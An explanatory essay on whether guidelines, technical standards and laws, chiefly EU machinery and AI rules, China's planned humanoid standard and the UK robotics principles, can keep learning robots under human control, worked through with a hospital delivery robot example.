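# Can guidelines and laws keep advanced robots under human control, or do they only treat machines as artefacts?

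## What the question is and what its terms mean

Robot governance means the ethics guidelines, technical standards and laws that people use to try to keep robots safe and under control. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction of the 1940s, the Laws of Robotics were commands built into the robots. The legal scholar Mahler (2024) notes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the European Union's safety law for machinery shares the first aim of Asimov's laws, avoiding harm to people, but addresses humans, not robots.

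Nearly all guidelines, standards and statutes on robots advise or bind the people who make, sell and use the machine, and treat the machine itself as a product or a tool. Critics think this approach doesn't account for what is new about machines that learn and act by themselves. If they are right, more rules of the same sort will not give people control. Some critics would rely instead on developers' moral awareness, meaning their ability to notice that a technical choice is a moral one and their disposition to act on it. Defenders of the law reply that a rule can class a machine as a thing and still govern it. Much of the disagreement depends on what "robot", "autonomy" and "control" mean.

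### Robots, autonomy and artefacts

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines a robot in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means driven by motors or similar devices. Under this definition, a chatbot is not a robot because it has no moving parts. Nor is an arm that a surgeon or bomb-disposal officer steers from a distance, which ISO classes separately as a "robotic device".

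The question concerns robots that use artificial intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes AI as entirely software, and robots as physical machines that sense the world and exert force on it. Not all robots use AI. Typical industrial robots still follow a fixed script, with very little sensing and no learning.

ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on sensing and the machine's current state, without human intervention. The word "intended" implies that somebody still picks the tasks. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps this definition. Philosophers use the same word for something much stronger, the self-government that makes a person responsible for what they do. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, warn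 against confusing the two senses. When engineers call a robot autonomous, they are describing how it functions, not crediting it with free will or any grasp of right and wrong.

Technical autonomy also comes in degrees. The best-known scale, for cars, runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar scale for robots in general and describes the human's role at each level. At the lowest level, a person controls the machine continuously. At higher levels, the person gives commands for single skills, then supervises fixed tasks, then steps in only on request, then oversees whole missions. At level 5, which the paper presents as an aspiration, the person only states goals and preferences. Another proposal, *ARC* (2026), grades robots from A0 (a person drives the machine remotely) to A5 (open autonomy). It offers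 no route to approval for A5 because the available evidence cannot yet support operation without any supervision or limits.

A single number can misrepresent a machine's autonomy, though. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, point out that one machine may perform some functions by itself and leave others to people, such as a sentry gun that finds targets autonomously but neither moves nor fires without a human. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), writing about software agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A company can build a very capable machine and still make it wait for approval.

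On the standard philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces back to Aristotle, an artefact is an object that someone makes intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. It can be hard to tell whether something qualifies, since a garden path that people wore into the grass by walking looks exactly like one they trod on purpose, and only the second is an artefact. Robots clearly qualify, because engineers build them deliberately, out of metal, plastic and code, to do a job. But the definition covers only how a thing came into being, so an artefact can still do things that nobody intended. In law, an artefact is usually a product, with an owner and someone who is responsible for it.

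### A hospital robot and three kinds of control

Mahler gives the example of a service robot that finds its way through a hospital by itself, among patients and staff, while carrying out various tasks. Suppose it fetches medicines from the pharmacy, takes samples to the laboratory and brings linen to the wards, and its navigation software learns from experience which corridors are busy at which hours.

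Much of this already exists. *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* (Quirke, 2026) reports that the lift manufacturer Schindler has adapted a hospital in Switzerland so that robots carrying meals, linen, medical equipment and rubbish can get around it more easily. Six delivery robots have worked in two Moscow hospitals since March 2026. By early July, they had travelled more than 2,000 kilometres, carried more than two tonnes of goods and freed almost 3,000 hours of staff time, according to city figures reported in the Russian newspaper Российская газета (*В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания медпомощи*, 2026).

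Human control is people's power to determine what a machine does. People can have that power over the hospital robot in three different ways.

They can **operate** it, which means directing its movements as they happen. A porter walks behind the robot with a hand-held control, or a technician drives it by joystick from another room. ISO's draft vocabulary calls this manual mode. It also describes a semi-autonomous mode, in which the program and a person steer at the same time and either can override the other. The person can correct the course, and the program can block a turn that would cause a collision. In autonomous mode nobody operates the robot. The hospital bought it to run in this mode, because one that needs a driver doesn't free any staff time.

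They can **supervise** it, which means watching the robot and being able to intervene. This is called human oversight. For example, a technician might watch the robot on a screen and stop it when it heads for a patient on crutches. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and becomes fully applicable in 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function. This function lets a person remotely stop the machine, start it or put it in a safe state, if they can see or otherwise assess the area where it is working. Mahler observes that the Regulation does not specify when someone must actually be supervising, or how a hospital should staff the role.

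A person with a stop button may still be unable to stop a robot in time. Firlej and Taeihagh, who studied American policy on autonomous weapons and vehicles, imagine a weapon that picks its own target and gives a human very little time to veto the attack. They ask whether anyone controls such a weapon, and cite an American delegation's remark that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgment. The technician with the screen could be in a similar position if the robot moves fast or there are thirty robots to watch.

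Finally, people can **set the terms** for building and using the robot. They exercise this control mostly before the robot moves. The manufacturer assesses the risks and, under the Machinery Regulation, must either confine the machine to a zone or equip it to detect obstacles. For a robot that only carries supplies, Mahler suggests, the zone might be the pharmacy and laboratory wings, where it meets few patients and the staff know how to behave around it. A robot that uses public corridors and waiting rooms must instead detect people well. If the robot's behaviour evolves through learning, its makers must also keep it within a defined "task and movement space". The hospital adds its own terms by choosing routes, hours and loads, and it can take the robot out of service. A legislature can prohibit a type of robot altogether.

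Engineers and lawyers also often describe human control in terms of a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human "in the loop", the machine acts only on a person's command, which comes close to operating it. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself and a person can override it, which is supervision. With the human "out of the loop", people neither operate nor supervise the machine, but they may still have set the terms on which it acts. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on robots and other embodied AI in critical infrastructure, describes its fully automated mode as one without routine human intervention but within safety constraints that people set beforehand, with fallback mechanisms in case of failure. Saying that a robot is "out of human control" is therefore ambiguous. The hospital robot on its nightly round has no operator, may or may not have a supervisor, and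 runs within limits that many people agreed on.

### Guidelines, standards and statutes

An ethics guideline is a published set of principles for makers or users that no court or regulator enforces. Governments, companies and international bodies wrote many of them between about 2015 and 2020. Among the most influential are the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which include transparency, safety, accountability and respect for human rights. A developer who signs up to such principles and then ignores them may lose some reputation but commits no offence. Philosophers disagree about what guidelines are worth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of the ethics of AI and robotics records verdicts ranging from "toothless" to useful work in progress.

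A technical standard, issued by a standards body, is much more specific. It may define a term, limit how fast a robot arm may move near a person, or describe how to test a brake. ISO's standards are voluntary, and ISO has no inspectors to enforce them, but they can still have legal effect. EU product law states safety requirements in general terms and lets manufacturers choose the technical solution. If a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has recognised for this purpose, the authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The maker of the hospital robot may choose another solution, but must then show by other means that the robot is safe.

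A statute binds people whether or not they have agreed to it, and public authorities and courts enforce it. The Machinery Regulation counts as a statute here because it applies as law throughout the EU. Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must assess whether it conforms and affix the CE mark, which shows compliance. The manufacturer cannot certify some riskier machines on its own, including those in which a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. For these machines, an independent assessor, which EU law calls a notified body, must examine the system. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the machine's safety-related decisions, so that an authority with a justified request can check them.

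The same concern can take any of these forms, and the form affects who can enforce it. In 2018 the US Department of Transportation issued voluntary guidance on automated vehicles in which it no longer assumed a human driver. Some American states meanwhile passed laws requiring a human safety driver in such cars. A company could disregard the federal guidance without penalty, but not the state laws.

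### The sceptical argument

The doubt about all these instruments is easiest to examine as a chain of numbered steps.

1. Guidelines and laws treat machines as artefacts.
2. Advanced robots act in ways that their makers neither direct nor foresee.
3. Rules for tools cannot govern what is no longer a mere tool.
4. Therefore such rules cannot restore human control.
5. Therefore the conscience of developers must do the work.

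Premise 1 describes the law, and the Machinery Regulation is a good example of what it describes. Mahler finds that the word "robot" has no function in the Regulation's text. The Regulation covers the hospital robot because the robot is "machinery", a term that could also describe an automatic door. Machinery is an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system.

Premise 2 describes the machines, and Firlej and Taeihagh give a technical reason for it: software that keeps learning from its own experience changes its behaviour, so no one can test it exhaustively beforehand. *ARC* makes a similar point about certificates, which record what a robot was like on one day even though its makers designed it to change. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) adds that systems that act directly on the world can cause harm that people cannot always correct or oversee. If so, there may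 also be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible.

Premise 3 matters most, because it connects the description of the law with the description of the machines. The European Parliament came close to it in a 2017 resolution, which suggested that robots' growing autonomy makes it questionable to class them as mere tools. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) predicts that robots will outgrow existing legal and ethical frameworks, and it proposes a new regulatory framework. Yet it also maintains that robots are "simply tools", though very special ones, and that humans are always responsible for them. *The Ethics of Robotics* (2010) comes closest to step 5, because it calls for ethical roboticists instead of ethical robots, but it also argues that regulation is needed. One can evidently accept several steps of the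 argument and reject the rest.

The word "restore" in step 4 implies that people once had the control in question. In a clear sense, they did have operating control. Funk and Coeckelbergh begin their history of tools with the hand axe, for which the user's body supplies the energy, the movement and the aim. Weaving machines and excavators took over the energy and some of the routine. Today's social robots also take over part of the problem-solving and some of the aims. For example, a robot might detect that its owner keeps forgetting the door key and start a memory game. A hospital that replaces a porter's trolley with a robot therefore deliberately gives up some operating control. It is less obvious what "restore" could mean for the other kinds of control. Nobody needed to supervise a trolley from a distance, and nobody had set limits on what it might learn, so people may have to establish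 these kinds of control for the first time when a new type of machine arrives.

Step 4 also does not follow from premise 1. The law classes the hospital robot as machinery, but whether the law can keep it out of the intensive care unit depends on other things, such as whether the zone limits hold, whether the technician can stop the robot in time, and whether the manufacturer has reason to fear the consequences of breaking the rules. Conversely, a legislature could stop treating robots as artefacts, write a code for them as a new kind of being, and find them no easier to control.

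## The case that law can keep people in control of robots

Regulators argue that although a statute can't command a robot, it can bind the people who design, sell and operate one. If these people can meet their legal duties only by building and running a robot that stays within limits and stops on command, then people control the robot, whether the law calls it a machine, a product or something else. On this view, premise 3 of the sceptical argument (rules for tools cannot govern what is no longer a mere tool) is flawed because the rules apply to the people responsible for the robot.

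The European Union's legislators had learning machines in mind when they wrote the Machinery Regulation, officially *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). In its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's reasons but impose no duties, they observe that newer machines can learn new actions and become more autonomous. They cite a February 2020 report by the European Commission, the EU's executive, which found "a number of gaps" in how existing product safety law dealt with such technologies. The legislators kept these machines in the existing legal category rather than creating a new one, and added duties for people, above all for the manufacturer, because it knows the design and production process in detail.

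The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in its consolidated form, sets out the duties in its articles and annexes. The manufacturer must put its name and postal address on the machine, keep the technical file for at least ten years, and hand over source code if the authorities need it to check compliance. A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine breaches the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it. Importers and distributors must be able to tell the authorities who supplied them and whom they supplied. An inspector who finds a dangerous robot in a hospital can therefore trace it to a company that the authorities can order to act.

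Responsibility also moves when somebody changes the machine. Suppose the hospital fits its delivery robot with an arm the manufacturer never planned for, and the robot becomes so top-heavy that it needs new stabilising measures. This is a "substantial modification", so the hospital now counts as the manufacturer and must assess the altered robot and declare that it conforms.

The Machinery Regulation mainly covers the design and sale of machines, so a hospital that only uses the robot as sold has few duties under it. Member states can make their own rules to protect workers and others when they install or use machines, as long as those rules don't require changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation. Regulators who say the law binds operators as well as makers are therefore relying partly on national workplace law.

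### Limits on what the robot may learn

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer of a hospital robot to begin with a repeated cycle of risk assessment. The manufacturer determines the machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. It identifies the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely each injury is, and decides whether to reduce the risk. Any reduction follows a fixed order. The manufacturer must first remove the hazard by design, then add protective devices against whatever hazard remains, and warn the user only as a last step.

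A frail patient might lean on the robot as if it were a walking frame. Nobody intended this use, but the assessment must cover such "readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer might first make the robot too heavy to tip, then add a sensor that halts it when someone pushes down on it, and finally put a warning in the instructions, but it may not go straight to the warning.

If a machine learns, the assessment must also cover hazards that might arise later from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, provided that they are foreseeable at the time of sale. The manufacturer must therefore consider what the robot may have learned after a year in the corridors. But the file won't include dangers that nobody could have foreseen, and premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that advanced robots act in ways their makers don't foresee.

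The Regulation adds limits that don't depend on predicting what the robot will do. The control system must not let the robot act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. People must be able to correct the machine "at all times" to keep it safe. Under these rules, the hospital robot may learn that the east corridor is crowded at eight in the morning and take another route, but it must not learn to save time by passing closer to people than its safety distance allows. Its engineers don't need to know which route it will take, as long as every route it could take lies within the limits.

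This is a good reply to the argument that unforeseen behaviour must be uncontrollable, because makers can limit the range of a robot's actions without predicting each one. But some limits are easier to enforce than others. A governor can cap a robot's speed and a map can keep it out of one wing of a building fairly easily, and neither limit need change as the robot learns about corridors. Keeping a safe distance from people is harder, because the robot must first recognise a person, who may be lying on the floor or hidden under a blanket in a wheelchair. The legislators allowed for such difficulties. The safety requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer need only come as close to it as possible.

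The robot must also keep data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems for one year after collecting it, and a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years. Both records are only for demonstrating conformity to the authorities, so these provisions don't themselves entitle an injured patient to the data. Liability law determines whether a patient can get compensation.

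### Supervising and stopping

The Machinery Regulation separates supervising autonomous mobile machinery from operating it. It defines such machinery as having a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". The remote function may only let the supervisor stop the robot, start it or make it safe, so the technician at the hospital's screen can't use it to steer the robot round a trolley.

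The information must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the robot's operation and movement, and must alert them when an unforeseen or dangerous situation calls for intervention. The robot must be unable to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The Regulation defines this function as "non permanent surveillance", so nobody has to watch the screen continuously, but the link must be on and a person must be available to respond. The Regulation does not cap the number of robots per supervisor.

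The remote commands are allowed to work only while the supervisor can see where the robot is working and the robot's protective devices are operational. Read literally, this rule also takes away the remote stop when the supervisor's video link drops, perhaps just when the stop is most needed. The drafters presumably worried more about someone restarting or moving a robot without seeing it. But the robot must perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's command, and a failed wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation.

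The rules on stopping show the same preference. Machines generally need an emergency stop, but only as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Separate rules replace the general ones for travel, which is most of what the hospital robot does. They require the robot to slow down, stop and brake safely at every speed, load and gradient that its manufacturer allows for. Its control system must never prevent it from stopping once someone has told it to. The manufacturer should also avoid creating work that involves "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and should have the robot communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

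So the Regulation's drafters wanted people to control a robot mostly by setting terms before it moves, with supervision as a second line of defence. This makes their case less vulnerable to the objection that a person with a stop button may be too slow. But control then depends heavily on whether the manufacturer has built those terms into the robot properly, and on who checks.

### Who checks the manufacturer

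For most machines, those outside the categories listed in an annex, the Machinery Regulation prescribes "internal production control", in which the manufacturer examines its own design and production. Only a short list of categories always needs an outside assessor, including vehicle servicing lifts and certain guards. The only robots on that list are those in which a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour ensures a safety function.

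Consider three versions of the hospital robot.

- A robot that follows a fixed map and stops when a conventional laser scanner detects an obstacle needs no outside assessment.
- If its software also learns which corridors are busy, it probably still needs none, because choosing an efficient route is not a safety function.
- If the system that detects people goes on learning after the sale, an independent assessor must examine it. The assessor's mandatory task extends only to that system, and not to the rest of the robot.

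According to the 2023 recitals, such systems need outside assessment because they depend on data, are opaque and autonomous, and connect to other systems, all of which might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm. The recitals exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. It is not entirely clear whether this exemption covers a common design in which engineers train a detector by machine learning and then freeze it before sale. The detector can no longer learn, but its behaviour came from training and was not programmed line by line.

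After completing the assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the robot's compliance, and then affixes the CE mark. Most robots will carry only the mark, but if an outside assessor was involved, the assessor's identification number follows it, so a hospital can tell from the label whether anyone other than the manufacturer has examined the robot.

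Self-certification is arguably a weak form of control, but the manufacturer has to sign for the result, and the authorities can demand its file. Under the Machinery Regulation, the Commission can also add a category of machine to the list without waiting for a new statute. If a category poses a serious inherent risk, the Commission can require outside assessment because standards are missing or because it is unclear how to assess the risks of a new technology. Neither ground depends on whether the machine is a mere tool, and the Commission could use this power for, say, humanoid robots in care homes.

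### Article 14 of the AI Act

Unlike the Machinery Regulation, which covers machines with or without AI, the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since August 2024, covers AI systems, including those that don't move anything. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. These requirements include the best-known legal rule on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*.

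The Article's basic duty is for the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Here too, oversight adds to safe design. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both.

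The provider must then deliver the system in a form that lets the overseers do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. If the Article applied directly to the hospital robot, those things would be roughly as follows.

1. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies. The technician would need to know, for example, that the robot has trouble with glass doors, and to notice when it starts taking strange detours.
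2. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine puts out. If the screen has shown "path clear" correctly ten thousand times, the technician should still have reason to look.
3. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available. A warning light that might mean either a low battery or a person on the floor would be a poor start.
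4. They must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A ward sister could send a porter with the medicine instead.
5. They must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a robot carrying blood samples through a fire door, a safe state may not be the spot where it happens to be.

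The first three items concern what the overseer knows, and the other two concern what the overseer can do. The Article evidently includes both because the power to stop the system would be of little use to a technician who couldn't tell when to use it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing and border cases.

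Article 14 is aimed at supervision and requires the provider to make effective oversight possible. Its fourth item also protects a modest part of the power to set terms, because the people on the spot can decide not to use the machine at all. There is separate evidence on whether overseers manage to intervene in time in practice.

### What changed in July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, makers of AI-enabled machines expected to have to comply with both laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Article 14 does not apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. The only provisions of the Act that do are the rule that defines the high-risk category, an article on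 testing in real-world conditions, and a group of closing provisions.

The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These additions have to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes that the Machinery Regulation has become the main framework for the technical compliance of AI with a safety function in a machine.

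The legislators gave duplication as their reason. They wrote in the recitals of the 2026 Regulation that applying both laws to the same machine "might lead to overlaps", and that the machinery sector needed simpler rules. They were partly right, since a manufacturer would have had to provide a stop function, consider foreseeable misuse and keep records under both laws. But the Machinery Regulation contains nothing comparable to the duty concerning automation bias, and it protects health and safety, whereas Article 14 also protects fundamental rights. The same recitals also state that the AI Act complements product laws in general "without duplicating them". Duplication is therefore a reason to merge some of the duties but not to drop any, and the legislators accepted this when they required the Commission to keep a consistent level of protection.

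Workers who share corridors with robots have a more specific reason for concern, because the list of provisions that the Commission must reflect leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act. That article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Commission's additions will go into an annex on the design and construction of machines, so they can require a good screen for the supervisor but are poorly suited to making the hospital put a trained person in front of it. National workplace rules may fill the gap, though better in some countries than in others.

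The result for a delivery robot without other high-risk functions is as follows.

| When the robot is first placed on the EU market | Machinery law | High-risk AI requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2027 | The 2006 directive | None in force |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with its limits on self-evolving behaviour | None beyond those limits |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The Machinery Regulation | The Commission's equivalents, including one for Article 14 |

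In December 2026, a new hospital robot in the EU still falls under the directive that the Commission's report found inadequate. Robots placed on the market under the directive before the changeover may remain in circulation afterwards. No robot maker yet has to comply with Article 14 or an equivalent. If a robot also identified strangers by their faces, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would apply directly to that function, because the Act separately lists remote biometric identification as high-risk. Those requirements would apply only from 2 December 2027.

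The move to Section B explains only part of the wait, because the 2026 Regulation also postponed the high-risk rules for products that stayed in Section A, likewise to 2 August 2028. Makers of those products must comply with Article 14 from that date even if the Commission is late, because the article is already law. Machinery makers will have no such requirement to meet until the Commission writes one, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can revoke the Commission's power to do so.

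### Late standards

Delay is a realistic worry, because technical standards have already been late. A requirement such as "effectively oversee" gives an engineer little guidance, so harmonised standards are supposed to turn it into something testable, such as how quickly an alert must reach the supervisor. In the 2026 Regulation, the legislators acknowledge that the standards for high-risk AI were not ready on time, and neither were many of the national authorities and assessment arrangements. They said they moved the dates because these delays jeopardised the rules' entry into application. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and all of the Act by August 2027.

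When a standard is missing, the Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers prove safety by other means. It also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" that serve the same purpose as a standard if the standards bodies refuse a request or miss their deadline, provided that no standard is likely to appear within a reasonable period. For AI in machines, the 2026 amendment lets manufacturers rely on standards written for the AI Act, once these exist, until machinery law has AI standards of its own.

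A lack of standards can also make the checks stricter. For instance, a company that sells person-detecting safety devices separately may certify them itself only if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must go to an outside assessor.

The delays weaken the regulators' case, but they don't support the sceptic's explanation that robots no longer fit the category of machinery. Legislators postponed the rules because committees and ministries had not finished their work. The practical effect can be similar, since the robots are already in use while the rules on overseeing them are still to come. But unfinished work calls for a different remedy, such as faster drafting or a power to restrict sales in the meantime.

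### Routes outside EU product law

Chinese regulators are planning rules to address the risk that people will grow too attached to robots, which EU machinery law barely covers. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened a consultation on a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, these robots are spreading quickly into home care, elderly care, childcare and public services without uniform binding rules.

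The ministry is asking for comments, from 3 to 9 December, on a project to write the standard, and nobody has to comply with it yet. Its list of requirements describes what the standard is meant to contain. Press reports have made the standard sound further along than it is. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026), for example, refers to "draft rules". Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, reports that the standard is one of nine mandatory standards planned for humanoids, covering subjects from mechanical safety to data recording, and that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it.

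The planned requirements are meant to give people different kinds of control. A humanoid would have to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, which puts the user "in the loop" for that one action. It would also need a one-click switch to turn off its emotional mode, so the user could intervene as a supervisor, but only over that function. The limit on "excessive emotional companionship" and the ban on inducing emotional dependence are rules that people set in advance for the designers. These will be harder to test than a switch because someone will have to decide how much companionship is excessive, for example for a widower who lives alone.

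A humanoid would also have to indicate that it is a robot for as long as it is on. This doesn't let the user control it, but people can hardly judge when to use their other powers if they mistake the machine for a person. Finally, each robot would carry a unique, tamper-proof code, which Stan explains is meant to link any ethics incident to the people answerable for it. The standard would give duties to regulators and to everyone who deals with the robot, from its developers to the firm that scraps it. The Chinese plan thus shares the basic design of EU law. It regulates the most humanlike robots on the market by assigning duties to the people around them.

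Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for robot research and development on 30 November. The guidelines call for mechanisms that let people intervene manually and take over control, so that they can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation. China thus includes the power to stop a robot in softer guidelines for researchers and, for one narrow function, in a planned mandatory standard, while the EU is writing it into binding machinery law.

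Product law does not cover some of the most dangerous robots. The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes, so its requirement that a hospital robot keep within a defined movement space does not apply to an armed robot. The relevant forum for autonomous weapons is the United Nations, where governments decided in November 2026 to start drafting rules. Agreed rules are still a long way off, and the kind of control they provide will depend on what governments choose. A ban on certain weapons would limit what states may build. Requiring a soldier to approve each attack would preserve something close to operating control. Requiring that a soldier be able to veto an attack would provide only supervision and, as Firlej and Taeihagh describe, the soldier would have very little time to use the veto.

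## The case that robots are artefacts and should be governed as such

Some roboticists and lawyers accept the sceptics' premise that guidelines and laws treat robots as artefacts, and think this is how robots should be treated. They think rules addressed to the robot would weaken human control, because its makers and owners could then blame the machine. The best-known statement of this view, the UK Principles of Robotics, began partly as a correction of Asimov's laws of robotics.

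### From Asimov's laws to the UK principles

Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two.

In September 2010, two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, law, the social sciences and the arts. The group drafted five principles, which appeared online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) republished them in a journal as *Principles of robotics*, with only minor corrections.

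The UK group argues that Asimov's laws wouldn't work in a real robot, because no robot can know every way a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what an order means. But the group's main objection is that the laws tell robots how to behave, as if robots were people, when the subjects of any law must be the humans who design and use robots. Suppose a hospital robot ran on Asimov's first law and reached a crowded lift while carrying insulin. It would have to decide whether a late delivery counts as harm through inaction, and whether pushing its way in counts as injury. Under the group's approach, the manufacturer and the hospital have to settle such questions.

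Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write the EPSRC principles, describes their origin in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). The EPSRC feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and wanted to draw attention to how safe robotics was. The researchers who wrote the principles added that robots are not responsible parties in law and that users should not be deceived about what robots can do, although they expected this to anger some of their colleagues. The principles therefore had a public-relations purpose, but the parts about responsibility and deception don't seem to have been written for that purpose.

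### The five principles

In the first principle, the group calls robots "multi-use tools" and asks designers not to build them solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. A user could probably turn any robot into a weapon, just as people can stab each other with butter knives, so the principle concerns what the designer builds the robot for. Most of the group would have preferred a rule without the exception, according to Bryson, but armies were already using robots as weapons and a principle that everyone knew to be false would have had less influence. She has since explained why the exception covers war and not policing: police may kill only in self-defence, and a robot has no self to defend. (This leaves out the officer who shoots to protect somebody else.)

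The second principle is that "humans, not robots, are responsible agents". Designers should make robots comply with existing law and fundamental rights as far as practicable. Privacy gets particular attention because a robot can often do its job better by collecting more data. A care robot might usefully record a frail person day and night and send the data to a hospital, but its designer has to weigh this benefit against the person's rights to privacy and to refuse treatment. The designer might add an off-switch or have the data deleted after a short time. Bryson points out that a family may come to treat such a robot as a pet and forget that, unlike a pet, it can pass on everything it hears.

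The third principle states that "robots are products", so designers should use processes that assure their safety and security. Under this principle, the robotics industry would adopt the kind of standards, tests and safety marks already used for toys and household appliances, along with protection against hackers. Bryson says the group wanted to stop manufacturers from avoiding liability by claiming that robots are unique. In her view, the maker of a robot should have exactly as much responsibility for it as the maker of a car or a power tool. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let owners and manufacturers build in "self-defence", such as taser shocks against thieves. This is stricter than ordinary law, under which the question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault.

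It is harder to treat a robot like a household appliance if it isn't clear what the robot is for. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, notes that what people understand by safety depends on how they describe the task, and that a robot's exact task within a complex system may be hard to identify. A kettle is for boiling water, but the hospital robot's task can be described in different ways. If the task is just to carry linen, the robot does it safely by arriving without hitting anyone, but if it includes sharing a corridor with confused patients, the designer also has to ask whether the robot frightens them.

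The fourth principle describes robots as "manufactured artefacts". Under it, designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that the robot is a machine. Its drafters found this principle the hardest to word. They don't object to a toy robot that comforts someone who can't keep a pet, or to a robot that sometimes seems intelligent. They worry that a manufacturer could tell an attached owner that the robot has needs, and then charge for meeting them. They suggest that owners should be able to find out what a robot really is and does, perhaps from a bar code or a public database. China's planned standard for humanoids would make a similar idea binding by requiring robots to declare that they are machines.

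The last principle is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Britain has a register of car keepers but not of dog or cat owners, and *Principles of Robotics* proposes treating robots like cars. It also considers a searchable online licence naming the manufacturer and the person who acquired the robot. The person named might not have to pay for all the damage, since a designer and a user can share the fault, but the victim would know whom to approach first. Bryson wants people to be able to trace a robot's owner just as a householder can use the number plate to trace the owner of an empty car that has smashed into the house.

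### Turning principles into a risk assessment

The principles are presented as a "living document" meant to inform debate, and nobody has to follow them. They are also too general to tell a design team when its robot is transparent enough. The British standard BS 8611, which incorporates the principles, gives designers a procedure. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, published it in April 2016 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2016) and replaced that edition with the current one in March 2023 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2023).

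The standard's basic concept is the ethical hazard, which includes psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. The BSI reasons that most physical hazards also cause fear and stress, so safety features are part of ethical design. Bryson notes that the 2016 edition lists as hazards deception, intended or not, and anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in nonhuman things.

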